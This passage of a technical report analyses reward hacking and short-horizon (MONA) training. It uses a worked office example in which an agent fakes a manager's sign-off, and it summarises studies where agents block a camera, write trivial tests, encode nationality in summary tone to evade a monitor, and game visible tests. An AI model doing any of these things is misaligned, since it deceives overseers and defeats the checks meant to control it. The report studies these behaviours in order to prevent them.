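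In a long task, such mistakes can add up. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) studied learners that rely on an estimate of future costs. In its example, the agent repeatedly chooses between a state with cost 0 and a state with cost 1. An agent that chooses well from then on has a future cost of 0 in the zero-cost state and 1 in the costly one. Suppose the estimates are slightly above 0.5 for the zero-cost state and slightly below 0.5 for the costly one. Each is wrong by a little more than 0.5, but the costly state now appears to have the lower cost, so a one-step learner chooses it every time. Its total discounted cost is γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 with a discount of 0.9 and 99 with a discount of 0.99, while the best policy has a total cost of 0.

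They also show that looking further ahead reduces the damage. If the estimates are off by about ε and the learner optimises over k steps before relying on them, the loss is at most on the order of

ε γᵏ / (1 − γᵏ)

With a discount of 0.9 and ignoring constant factors, this comes to 9ε for one step, about 1.4ε for five and 0.5ε for ten. In four simulated robot tasks with continuous movements, where the estimates were rough, one-step learners learned very little, but learners did well when the horizon covered about 20% to 30% of the episode. A developer who wants to keep the horizon at one step, as MONA does, needs better forecasts to compensate.

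The limited evidence on MONA itself fits this. In the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for one experiment, an agent trained with exact forecasts did the intended task 99.9% of the time. In a small pilot by Heath on the same task, the best agent trained with learned forecasts did it 11.9% of the time. Neither agent hacked its reward. The runs with learned forecasts were far shorter, so the forecasts may not explain the whole difference.

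### Copying the expert's actions

An overseer who can't estimate how an action will affect later steps may still have records of an expert doing the task. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model at each step for choosing the same action as an expert in a successful run. The expert had already considered later steps when choosing each action, so the overseer doesn't have to forecast anything.

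Hu and colleagues' analysis assumes that each task has a single shortest solution. The chance of completing the task without a detour is then the chance of matching the expert at the current step, multiplied by the chance of completing the rest without one. Over 20 steps, an agent that matches the expert 95% of the time at each step succeeds about 36% of the time, and one that matches 99% of the time succeeds about 82% of the time. They prove that one-step training can't lower this chance if the improvement on the expert's states carries over to all other states. That is a strong assumption, because an agent that makes a mistake soon reaches states that the expert's records don't cover.

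The tests used simulated cooking tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the learner and a 70-billion-parameter model as the expert. Each task had ten kitchens that the learner had not seen in training. The table shows how many of these kitchens each model completed the recipe in. The middle column is for the small model trained only to imitate the expert's text, and the last column is for the same model after one-step reinforcement learning as well.

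| Task | Expert | Imitation only | With one-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese sandwich | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Burger | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Cheeseburger | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Double cheeseburger | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each task had ten kitchens, so a difference of one or two could be luck, but one-step training raised the score on all four tasks. The small model also did better than the expert on two of them, probably because it learned only from the expert's successful runs.

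An office overseer could use the same method with recorded episodes in which a careful employee always obtained the sign-off. This would take less knowledge than forecasting values, but the reward would be less informative. If the employee read the confidential file and then obtained a sign-off, an agent would score 0 for reading the public file instead, and also 0 for skipping the sign-off. In the office table, reading the public file lowers the value by 0.1, whereas skipping the sign-off when the report is already scheduled lowers it by 5.9.

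## Does remembering past steps give the agent a reason to plan ahead again?

In the office task, a sign-off reduces the agent's reward by 0.1 now and changes the machine's memory so that the agent can earn 1 at the next step. An agent that asks for a sign-off because of that later reward is planning ahead, which is what the overseer's forecasts were for. The agent may also be able to change the memory without a person's agreement. If the event detector misclassifies the agent's own note as a sign-off, writing the note has the same effect and reduces the reward by less. Whether training encourages the note depends on which rewards are credited to the step where the agent writes it.

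### What a control incentive is

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse questions of this kind with *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram has a node for each variable in the task and an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects, and the arrows never form a loop. One node is the agent's decision, some are utilities (the rewards that training maximises), and the rest are facts about the world. Arrows into the decision show which facts the agent can observe when it decides.

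In one of their examples, a program chooses posts for a user and earns a reward for clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want posts that interest the user. But posts can also change the user's opinions, and a user with stronger emotions may click more predictably, so the best policy for earning clicks may be to stir up those emotions.

The agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if influencing that variable is a way to raise its reward. Everitt and colleagues make this exact by imagining that the agent could change one variable X while leaving its other effects alone. Let o be what the agent observes, U its total reward, and X_d the value that X would have had if the agent had chosen d. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some decision d gives

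E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where U(X_d) is the total reward if X takes the value X_d and everything else follows from the decision the agent really made.

Checking this for every policy would be slow, but they prove that checking the arrows is enough. A diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X, so X_d is the same as X, or X can't affect any utility. The two expectations are equal in both cases. Conversely, for any diagram that has such a path, they show how to choose numbers that make the incentive appear.

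The program that chooses posts could instead earn a reward for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts might still change those opinions as a side effect, but that would not increase the program's reward.

The method needs only the causal structure, which often follows from the training design. It doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether it's bad. A control incentive over the office machine's memory could lead an agent to ask a manager for a sign-off or to fake one.

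### Why one-step training removes the incentive over later steps

Farquhar and colleagues apply this criterion to MONA. In their diagram, action aᵢ leads to state sᵢ, which determines the rewards for that step and helps determine the next state. The criterion covers a single decision, so the analysis takes one action at a time and treats the agent's later choices as part of the environment. Their Theorem 3.1 has two parts:

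- Under ordinary full-horizon training, the agent has a control incentive at action aᵢ over every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode.
- Under MONA, it has one over sᵢ, the immediate reward rᵢᴵ and the approval rᵢᴬ, but not over any later state or reward.

For full-horizon training, every reward from step i onwards is a utility. Take any such reward rⱼ. The diagram contains the path

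aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

so the criterion gives a control incentive on everything along it. Under MONA, the only utilities for action aᵢ are rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, and the paths to them are

aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴵ and aᵢ → sᵢ → rᵢᴬ

Later states and rewards have no arrows leading back to these two, so no path from the action to a utility passes through a later state.

Under the theorem, the agent still has a control incentive over its own approval. It can gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is, but no longer by preparing a situation in which later actions will look good.

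### Adding the memory to the diagram

The extension to reward machines is this report's own. As before, u and u′ are the memory states before and after the step, and σ is the list of detected events. The arrows follow from the definition of the machine:

- The action affects σ.
- u and σ determine the reward for the current step.
- u and σ also determine u′.
- u′ affects the rewards and memory states of later steps.

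Suppose training reinforces each action only by its own step's reward. The action affects the new memory state, u′, but no arrow runs from u′ to that reward, so there is no control incentive on u′. There is none on the old memory state either, because the action comes too late to change it. The agent can read its memory and behave differently in Clear and Restricted, and its actions will often change the memory. But training doesn't favour an action for the memory state it produces. The same holds if an overseer sets the approval, as long as the overseer looks only at the old memory state and the action.

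The events are the only thing the agent can still manipulate, because its action affects the current reward through σ. If the detector mislabels an action, the agent could gain from it immediately through a single-step hack.

In the finer diagram, the agent has a control incentive over the new memory u′ only if the approval depends on u′. Treating the pair (s, u) as one state, as the previous sections did, makes the difference between u and u′ easy to miss, because Theorem 3.1 then gives a control incentive over the whole pair that the action leads to, including u′.

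### How the incentive comes back

Training with a horizon longer than one step is enough to give the agent a reason to plan ahead again. The next step's reward depends on the machine state u′, so once that reward counts towards the action, there is a path from the action through u′ to a utility. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA with a horizon of M steps, which adds up the next M immediate rewards and uses the overseer's approval for what comes after. Unlike discounting, this gives near rewards a high weight and rewards beyond the horizon none.

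Rewards beyond the horizon can still have an indirect effect if M is above 1. With a two-step horizon in the office, the agent chooses a file based on the rewards in steps 1 and 2. But its action in step 2 depends on the reward in step 3, so that reward also affects the choice of file. Farquhar and colleagues expect this effect to be hard to predict but less harmful than optimising for the later reward directly. They also point out that an agent can stumble on a hack longer than its horizon if the preparation happens to bring high rewards in the short term.

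An approval score computed from the updated memory has the same effect as a longer horizon, even though training still counts only one step. The path is then

action → σ → u′ → approval

The previous section's forecasts add the value of the memory state that an action leads to, and without them the agent never asked for a sign-off. The overseer therefore needs the agent to have a control incentive over the memory, provided that the only profitable way to reach Clear is the honest one.

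A developer can also accidentally restore the incentive to plan ahead through the training algorithm. Some algorithms add up all the scores in an episode and reinforce every action by the total. Even if each step's approval was judged carefully, the approval for sending the report then also reinforces whatever the agent did to the memory beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues give the same warning about *process supervision*, in which an overseer scores the steps of a solution. If training passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent learns steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, including by means the overseer can't detect. In their own policy-gradient training, they split each recorded episode into one-step episodes before updating the agent, so that no score could reinforce an earlier action.

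### The office agent with a fooled detector

Suppose the detector misclassifies the agent's own note as a sign-off, so the note moves the machine from Restricted to Clear. The note still carries a penalty of 0.05, half that of a sign-off, and everything else in the three-step office task stays the same. The final column gives the total under the office table with a correct detector.

| Training | Choice in step 2 | Recorded total | Correct total |
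|---|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon | Writes the note | 1.25 | −4.75 |
| One-step, no forecast | Carries on | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One-step, forecast from the recorded memory | Writes the note | 1.25 | −4.75 |
| One-step, overseer judges the note itself | Obtains a sign-off | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under full-horizon training, reading the confidential file, writing the note and sending the report earns a total reward of 0.3 − 0.05 + 1 = 1.25. The honest route earns 1.2, so the agent learns to fake the sign-off. This is a multi-step hack because writing the note loses 0.05 by itself, and sending the report without a note or a sign-off earns −5.

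Under one-step training without a forecast, the note is just an action with a 0.05 penalty. The agent carries on and then holds the report, as it did when the detector worked.

Now suppose the overseer adds a forecast by looking up the value of the recorded memory state. Clear is worth 1 after step 2, so in training the agent earns −0.05 + 1 = 0.95 for the note and −0.1 + 1 = 0.9 for the sign-off. It therefore fakes the sign-off by writing the note, although its horizon is only one step. The overseer used the same values in the previous section, where they produced the best possible agent.

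An overseer who looks at the note itself can see that nobody has agreed to anything. The agent shouldn't send the report at that point, so the forecast is 0 and the note earns −0.05. Obtaining a sign-off still earns 0.9, and the agent asks for one.

The gap between 0.95 and 0.9 comes from the larger penalty for asking. If the machine subtracted 0.1 for the note too, the two actions would tie. But a real person sometimes refuses. If that happened one time in ten, asking would be worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and the note would be worth more with either penalty. The agent's incentive to fake a sign-off grows as the person becomes more likely to refuse.

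Even the careful overseer doesn't fix the reward machine. If a note has already put the record in Clear, sending the report in step 3 earns +1, and one-step training reinforces sending it. The overseer's judgement in step 2 only stops the agent from learning to put the record in that state.

### MONA's three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether a short horizon has this effect in practice. In the two tasks with language models, both of which used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, they gave full-horizon and one-step training the same rewards, so only the horizon differed.

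In the coding task described earlier, the model writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model could already solve most of these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the program's score.

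After about 500 training steps, the full-horizon agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, full-horizon training earned more measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

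Interviewing Lindner, Filan questioned how much of this came from MONA. If trivial and thorough tests earn the same score, one-step training gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Lindner agreed that the model's existing habits would then matter. He thought the model scoring the tests had probably also given thorough ones higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers hadn't run a version without that advantage for thorough tests. Similarly, the office agent avoids the note because writing it reduces the reward by 0.05. Without that penalty, one-step training without a forecast would give the agent no reason to prefer either writing the note or carrying on.

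In the loan task, the model first summarises a loan application, then accepts or rejects the applicant after reading only the summary. It is supposed to ignore nationality. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicts the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. The right answer is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary.

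MONA reached about that limit, while full-horizon training exceeded it, and neither agent noticeably triggered the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The full-horizon agent's score fell sharply, which shows that nationality was driving its decisions, while the MONA agent's score barely changed. The full-horizon agent had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described one Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little disposable income.

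The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

**Blocking a camera.** In *Camera Dropbox*, an agent on a 4 × 4 grid has to push a box into a hole. There are two boxes, and the agent earns 1 for each one it pushes in. A camera ends the episode when it detects the first box going in, so the agent should get only one reward. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps.

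The researchers used the exact values of a policy that puts in one box and stops as the approval. With a one-step horizon, the agent followed that policy, and with longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent did the intended task less reliably with a short horizon and needed a longer one to do well. Even with large errors, some horizon gave good results without hacking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, though it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

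The safe horizon depends on how complicated the hack is. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before it started hacking. A developer can't rely on a short horizon without knowing how many steps the easiest hack takes. In the office, faking the sign-off takes two steps, so even a two-step horizon is too long.

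The researchers also used MONA to train an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA can undo a learned hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

Heath checked the data that the researchers released for neural-network agents in this task. The full-horizon agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. Heath's check confirms what the data show, but it didn't independently repeat the training.

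Heath's own runs used the learned approval mentioned in the previous section. This approval was the difference between one classifier's estimate of the probability of intended behaviour and another's estimate of the probability of hacking. The best run, which reached 11.9% intended behaviour, lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything also fails at hacking, so the absence of hacking in these runs is weak evidence about learned approval.

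### When approval depends on what happens next

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a seemingly harmless kind of approval in the loan task. A frozen model, which training doesn't change, read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour, because the frozen model decided in its place. The hacking still came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality.

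In the diagram, the path now runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval. Having a frozen agent take the later steps doesn't help if it relies on the same record the trained agent would have used. Similarly, in the office example, suppose a frozen agent finishes the job from wherever the trained agent left it and sends the report whenever the machine is in Clear. After a faked sign-off, the frozen agent sends the report and earns 1, so the note gets an approval of 1.

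The researchers also tested how much the loan agent's hack relied on its own second step by comparing its reward with the reward a frozen model earned from the same summaries. Early in full-horizon training the difference was small, so the agent was mostly exploiting how any reader would respond to a slanted summary. The difference grew later, as the agent learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the hidden information, which made the hack truly multi-step.

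The researchers list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe. The previous section described some of them. The right-hand column below shows how each applies to the note that fools the office detector.

| Source of the approval | Approval for the note |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Low, since they would still need a real sign-off |
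| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | Low if they see that the note isn't a sign-off |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | High if it foresees that the machine will accept the note |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or for real, and its reward sets the approval | High if they trust the record and send the report |
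| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | High if the simulator copies the detector's mistake |
| The agent finishes the task for real | High, as in full-horizon training |

MONA's experiments with language models used the kind of approval in which the overseer predicts how useful the action will be. With a reward machine, that method is safe only if the overseer judges the action itself. An overseer who saves time by looking up the value of the new memory state is in effect using a method further down the table, because that value comes from the rewards the machine will give later.

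### Ngo's objections

One of the objections to short-sighted training that the researcher Richard Ngo published in 2020 is that looking ahead when giving approval brings back the problem that the short horizon was supposed to remove. Filan gave Lindner the example of an AI writing a book, where the overseer scores the first paragraph by imagining the rest. If the overseer imagines a book that sells well but doesn't notice that it will be propaganda for AI, the paragraph earns approval as the first step of a plan that the overseer would reject.

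Lindner accepted that a harmful long-term plan can be the best policy under such approval, but said training is unlikely to find it because each small change to the agent has to earn more approval immediately. Filan then described a hypothetical case where each change does earn more approval. An AI makes chemicals, and one of them happens to make the overseer slightly woozy and cheerful. The overseer imagines feeling good later and approves, so the next batch is a little stronger. Lindner had no answer to this example on its own terms. He said that the later reward was leaking into the approval and that designers have to prevent this, though he knew of no general method.

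Lindner and Filan narrowed down when this goes wrong. An action earns no extra approval if the overseer doesn't foresee that it will lead to a high reward, or if the overseer foresees the reward but also sees that the agent would get it by bad means. The dangerous case is when the overseer foresees the reward but misses what is wrong with it. Lindner thought this was unlikely with a person who thinks a plan through, and more likely with a prediction market. Filan suggested another case, in which the agent sets up a company or a program to pursue a goal and the overseer can predict that it will succeed but not how.

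A reward machine makes the dangerous case more likely than Lindner's answer suggests. Its memory state is meant to determine later rewards without recording how the agent reached that state. An overseer who sees "Clear" knows that the report will earn a reward of 1, but not whether a manager or a note cleared the restriction.

Ngo also argued that the distinction between approval and reward is thinner than it looks. Let M(s, a) be any set of one-step training scores. Then full-horizon training on the reward

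R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max M(s′, a′)]

has the same best policy, where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′ and is 0 at the end of the episode. The office shows how this works with γ = 1. The careful overseer's score for faking the sign-off is −0.05, and the best score in the next step is 1, so R is −1.05. A genuine sign-off gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, as in the original table. Full-horizon training on R would therefore ask for the sign-off, because the fake now costs 1.05 instead of 0.05.

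The equivalence is correct, but someone can write down R in advance only if they know that the note fools the detector. Full-horizon training rewards the agent for exploiting a flaw even if nobody has noticed it, whereas one-step training does so only if the overseer's forecast includes the payoff. Defenders of short-sighted training similarly argue that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, while a small error in approval usually just makes one action slightly too attractive.

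Much of the dispute depends on whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating how good its results will be. If not, a useful overseer of a very capable agent will end up approving whatever leads to high reward, as Ngo feared. If an overseer can also recognise a good or bad way of working, approval adds something that the reward lacks. The office example supports the second view, since anyone can tell, without forecasting anything, that writing your own permission slip is wrong. But that case is easy, and the method is meant for agents whose actions are much harder to judge.

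Ngo's other objection is that short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce a short-sighted agent. If approval depends on long-term effects, an agent can score well by working out those effects itself, and may then be able to plan for other ends. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave. They add that earlier training might give a model a character that leads it to pursue hacks MONA doesn't encourage. The agent that learned to stop blocking the camera is some evidence that MONA can override an existing habit, but it was a small network in a grid world with exact approval.

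### Cutting the path to the memory

*Decoupled approval* protects the feedback from the action it concerns. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent takes one action and asks the overseer about another, which it samples separately. Ordinary approval always concerns the action the agent has just taken.

Suppose that writing the note misleads the overseer into adding 1 to whatever score they give in that step. The honest scores are 0.9 for a sign-off, −0.05 for the note and 0 for carrying on. With ordinary approval, the note always benefits from its own effect and gets 0.95, which beats the sign-off. With decoupled approval, the note sometimes inflates the score of another action. If the agent takes each of the three actions a third of the time, every action's average score rises by the same third of a point:

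| Action | Ordinary approval | Decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a sign-off | 0.9 | 1.23 |
| Write the note | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Carry on | 0 | 0.33 |

The sign-off comes out ahead again because the inflation is the same whichever action the overseer is scoring. If reading the note persuaded the overseer that notes in particular are acceptable, the note's score would rise more than the other actions' scores, and decoupling wouldn't cancel the difference.

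Decoupling also doesn't correct an honest mistake in the forecast. If an overseer predicts that a note would put the machine in Clear and looks up that state's value, the note gets 0.95 even when the agent has done something else. Farquhar and colleagues' frozen-model approval, which they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval, didn't prevent hacking.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the agent's incentive to influence one chosen variable. They call a variable *delicate* if the agent shouldn't use it as a means to an end. In their example, a person stands on a short path. The agent can take a longer path for a small reward, or push the person into the river and take the short path. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person. With a path-specific objective, training computes the reward as if the person were still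 on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the longer path. The agent can still respond to the person's real position, so it takes the short path if the person is in the river for some other reason.

A developer could try to treat the reward machine's memory as delicate, so that the agent has no incentive to influence it. To score the actions in step 2, training would compute later rewards as if the machine had stayed in Restricted, where the best choice is to hold the report. The note would then earn −0.05, the sign-off −0.1 and carrying on 0. The agent would therefore carry on without faking a sign-off or asking for one, which makes it as useless as the one-step agent without a forecast.

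The developer needs to block one path to the memory and keep the other:

asking → a person agrees → memory → later reward

writing a note → memory → later reward

Training would have to score the note as if it had not changed the memory, while still letting a person's agreement change it. That requires knowing whether a person really agreed, which the detector got wrong. For a sample of training episodes, a developer could ask the manager afterwards whether they had agreed. This is compatible with MONA because it establishes what happened in the step itself, without using anything that followed from it.

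## How can the record itself be exploited?

The office record can go wrong even when no detector is fooled. Design faults in the list of events, the sign-off, the table of rewards or the stored memory state can give the agent approval it hasn't earned. Because the machine carries its state from one step to the next, one mistake can also affect many scores.

### Why errors last

Without memory, a false event spoils the score for one step. With memory, it can put the machine in the wrong state, and every later score that depends on the state is then wrong until another event corrects it. Suppose the detector has a 1% chance at each step of reporting a sign-off that never happened, and the agent works for 50 steps after reading a confidential file. The chance of at least one false sign-off is

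1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395

or about 39.5%. If nothing corrects the record, that is also the chance that the machine is wrongly in Clear when the agent sends the report.

Corrections only partly solve the problem. If one step in ten is a new confidential read, which the detector always reports, a false sign-off lasts about ten steps on average. The record is then wrong about 9% of the time, nine times the detector's own error rate.

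The office detector can make four errors that leave the machine in the wrong state:

| Detector error | Memory state | Effect on the next send | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a confidential read | Clear | Rewards a forbidden send | A detected read, or a real sign-off |
| Reports a false sign-off | Clear | Rewards a forbidden send | A detected read, or a real sign-off |
| Reports a false read | Restricted | Penalises a permitted send | A detected sign-off |
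| Misses a sign-off | Restricted | Penalises a permitted send | A detected sign-off |

A false report of a send is worse. If it comes while the machine is in Restricted, the machine moves to Violated and the episode ends, so nothing can correct the error.

Errors that leave the machine in Restricted waste people's time, because the agent has to ask again. It is more dangerous when an error leaves the machine in Clear. Full-horizon training makes these errors more common because it reinforces whatever the agent did before a rewarded send. A developer who measures a 1% error rate on ordinary episodes may find a much higher rate after training.

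### Working with an unreliable detector

A detector that is usually right can still be wrong about many of the rare events it reports. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, give the example of a robot in a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. Its coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. If the robot visits every cell once, the sensor should correctly detect about two coffee machines and raise about one false alarm, so a report of coffee has only a 65% chance of being correct.

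The simplest way to handle such a detector is *thresholding*, which counts an event as having happened if its probability is above some cutoff. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that this tolerated small errors but failed whenever an error moved the probability across the cutoff. In one of the paper's examples, a car must not run a red light, but its camera only faces forwards, so it can't see the light when reversing. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding counts a car reversing through the junction as having passed a green light. Li, Chen and colleagues trained agents on this task in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), and the thresholding agent often ran the red light in reverse.

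The cutoff also has to suit the detector. Parac and colleagues tested sensors whose reports were right 80% of the time. Their agent did well with a cutoff of 0.7, but with a cutoff of 0.9 the program rejected every event and couldn't learn a reward machine.

The alternative is to keep a probability for each memory state, called a *belief*. If b(u) is the current probability of memory state u, and P(σ) is the probability that the events σ occurred in this step, the new belief is

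b′(u′) = Σ b(u) P(σ), summed over every u and σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′

An overseer can then weight the rewards by the belief. Suppose the office machine is certainly in Restricted, and a note arrives with a 65% chance of being a genuine sign-off. The belief in Clear becomes 0.65, and sending the report earns 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × (−5) = −1.1, so the agent does better by holding it. Thresholding the belief at 0.5 would have given the full +1. Sending earns a positive reward only if the belief in Clear is above 5/6.

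But the formula treats every step as fresh evidence. If the agent sends the same note again, the belief rises again:

| Copies of the note | Belief in Clear | Reward for sending the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The copies are either all genuine or all fake, so the belief should have stayed at 0.65. Parac and colleagues get the same three beliefs for a robot that stands still in front of something that may be a coffee machine.

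Agents do exploit this error. In a mining task, Li and colleagues' agent had to collect gold and deliver it to a depot, but couldn't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. Digging twice in a cell with a 30% chance of gold raised the agent's belief that it had gold to 51%, although the second dig could reveal nothing new, and the trained agent dug in the same cell again and again. In another task, a household robot had to make sure that the chores in a kitchen were done. Each chore had a one-in-three chance of already being done. After t steps outside the kitchen, the robot's belief that a given chore was done had risen to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ, which is 98% after ten steps, and the robot often never went in.

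These agents earned true rewards during training, so they misled only themselves. An agent whose approval depends on the belief would gain from misleading the record. Parac and colleagues did compute training rewards from the belief, and they report that the fault made little practical difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but false detections in their main experiments were random, so no action could reliably produce one. An agent could reliably exploit a note that always looks 65% genuine.

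In the office example, a designer could count each message only once. Li and colleagues did the equivalent in the mining task by updating the belief only on the first dig in each cell, which made the agent much more robust. Repeats are harder to spot when pieces of evidence are similar but not identical, such as two notes worded differently. Their more general solution is to train a network to predict the memory state directly from the whole history. In all their tasks, agents with this network did about as well as agents that knew the true state. The network needs training episodes labelled with the true memory state, and they used 2,000 of these in three of the tasks. To train an office overseer this way, people would have to establish what happened in a large sample of episodes, and the sample might still contain few of the rare events that matter most.

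### Learning a machine that tolerates noise

If the machine itself comes from recorded histories, detector errors can also corrupt the table, because the searches described earlier try to fit every recorded event. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, introduced a method that tolerates such errors in grid worlds. The 2026 version, which also handles continuous movement, works like this:

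1. For each recorded episode, the program uses the detector's probabilities to draw ten possible histories of events.
2. It gives each history a weight, which is larger if the same history came up often.
3. A solver looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, which is the machine's size plus the weights of the histories it gets wrong.
4. The agent trains with this machine and a belief over its memory states. If the final beliefs fit the known outcomes of the episodes too poorly on average, the program learns a new machine.

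In the grid-world office, the agents had to fetch coffee, fetch coffee and mail, or visit four places in order. When sensor reports were right 90% of the time, the new method solved all three tasks about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine. At 80%, it still solved both fetching tasks but did worse at visiting the four places because of one difficult set of maps. An older method that ignored noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

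In these tests, only the sensor for the first required event was unreliable, except in the coffee and mail task, where both sensors were. Longer tasks were also harder. At 80% reliability, agents did well on sequences of up to three places, began to struggle at four and did far worse at five. The researchers explain that error-free examples become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. If each of five events has an 80% chance of being recorded correctly, only about a third of episodes have all five right.

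When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine performed better than the correct one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of falsely detecting coffee and delivery added up at every step until the belief wrongly indicated that the task was over. This error built up more slowly with the learned machine. So a machine that matches the rule exactly isn't always the best choice with a poor detector.

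An office designer could apply this idea by hand. If the machine returned to Clear only after reports of a sign-off in two consecutive steps, the chance of a false return in 50 steps would fall from 39.5% to about 0.5%. This assumes that the two errors are independent. Repeated notes break that assumption, so the second report should come from a different source, such as the manager's own calendar or mail system.

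The method requires certainty about how each episode ended. Parac and colleagues suggest that a supervising person could judge this, which is reasonable when the task is delivering coffee, but in an office, nobody may notice that a confidential report went out without a sign-off. The method also can't make up for bad detectors. When the researchers replaced their simulated sensors with trained classifiers of uneven quality, even the agent with the correct machine fell short of the best performance.

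### Events that nobody listed

Even a perfect detector reports only the events on its list. Suppose the agent puts the report in a shared folder that a client can open. The office table has no entry for this, so it counts as carrying on, which earns 0 and leaves the machine in Restricted. Confidential text can also reach the agent through a search result or a colleague's email, without the agent opening a confidential file.

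The agent can exploit the shared folder if the reward and the penalty depend on different things. Suppose the agent earns 1 when the client has the report, but the −5 penalty applies only to the event "send". Uploading the report in Restricted then earns the reward without the penalty.

Programming has a comparable problem, because tests check only the cases that someone wrote down. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked that the features worked together, as the written specification required. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query.

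Nearly all agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but they did worse on the hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong, because an honest attempt that contains bugs also produces a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with bugs causing some of them. Either way, good results on listed cases were weak evidence of good results on combinations of them, and a rulebook with many events has far more combinations than anyone will check.

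Learned machines can also leave out a required event if the environment has always forced it to happen. In an example from Parac and colleagues, a robot can reach the office only after it has been to the coffee machine. Their method would learn a machine that requires only the office, since no recorded history could show that coffee matters. If software had always blocked the office agent from sending without a sign-off, a machine learned from its records could also omit the sign-off. That machine would wrongly approve sending without a sign-off if someone later removed the block.

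A designer can reduce the problem by defining events according to their effects. "Send" could mean any action that makes information available outside the organisation, whichever tool the agent uses. The designer can also make the table forbid unfamiliar actions in Restricted until a person has classified them, though both changes will stop some harmless work.

### Sign-offs that cost too little

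The reward machine can't observe whether a person has looked at the confidential material and decided that it may be shared outside the organization, so it uses a sign-off as a proxy. Even a genuine sign-off doesn't guarantee that this happened. The agent might bury the request at the end of a long message, show the manager a harmless draft, or ask whichever manager reads least.

The agent might also keep asking for approval. Suppose that in a long episode with the office rewards, careful reviewers would approve a doubtful report only one time in five, and the agent can ask without limit. It needs five requests on average, for a total penalty of 0.5. Sending the report earns 1, so full-horizon training favours asking until someone says yes.

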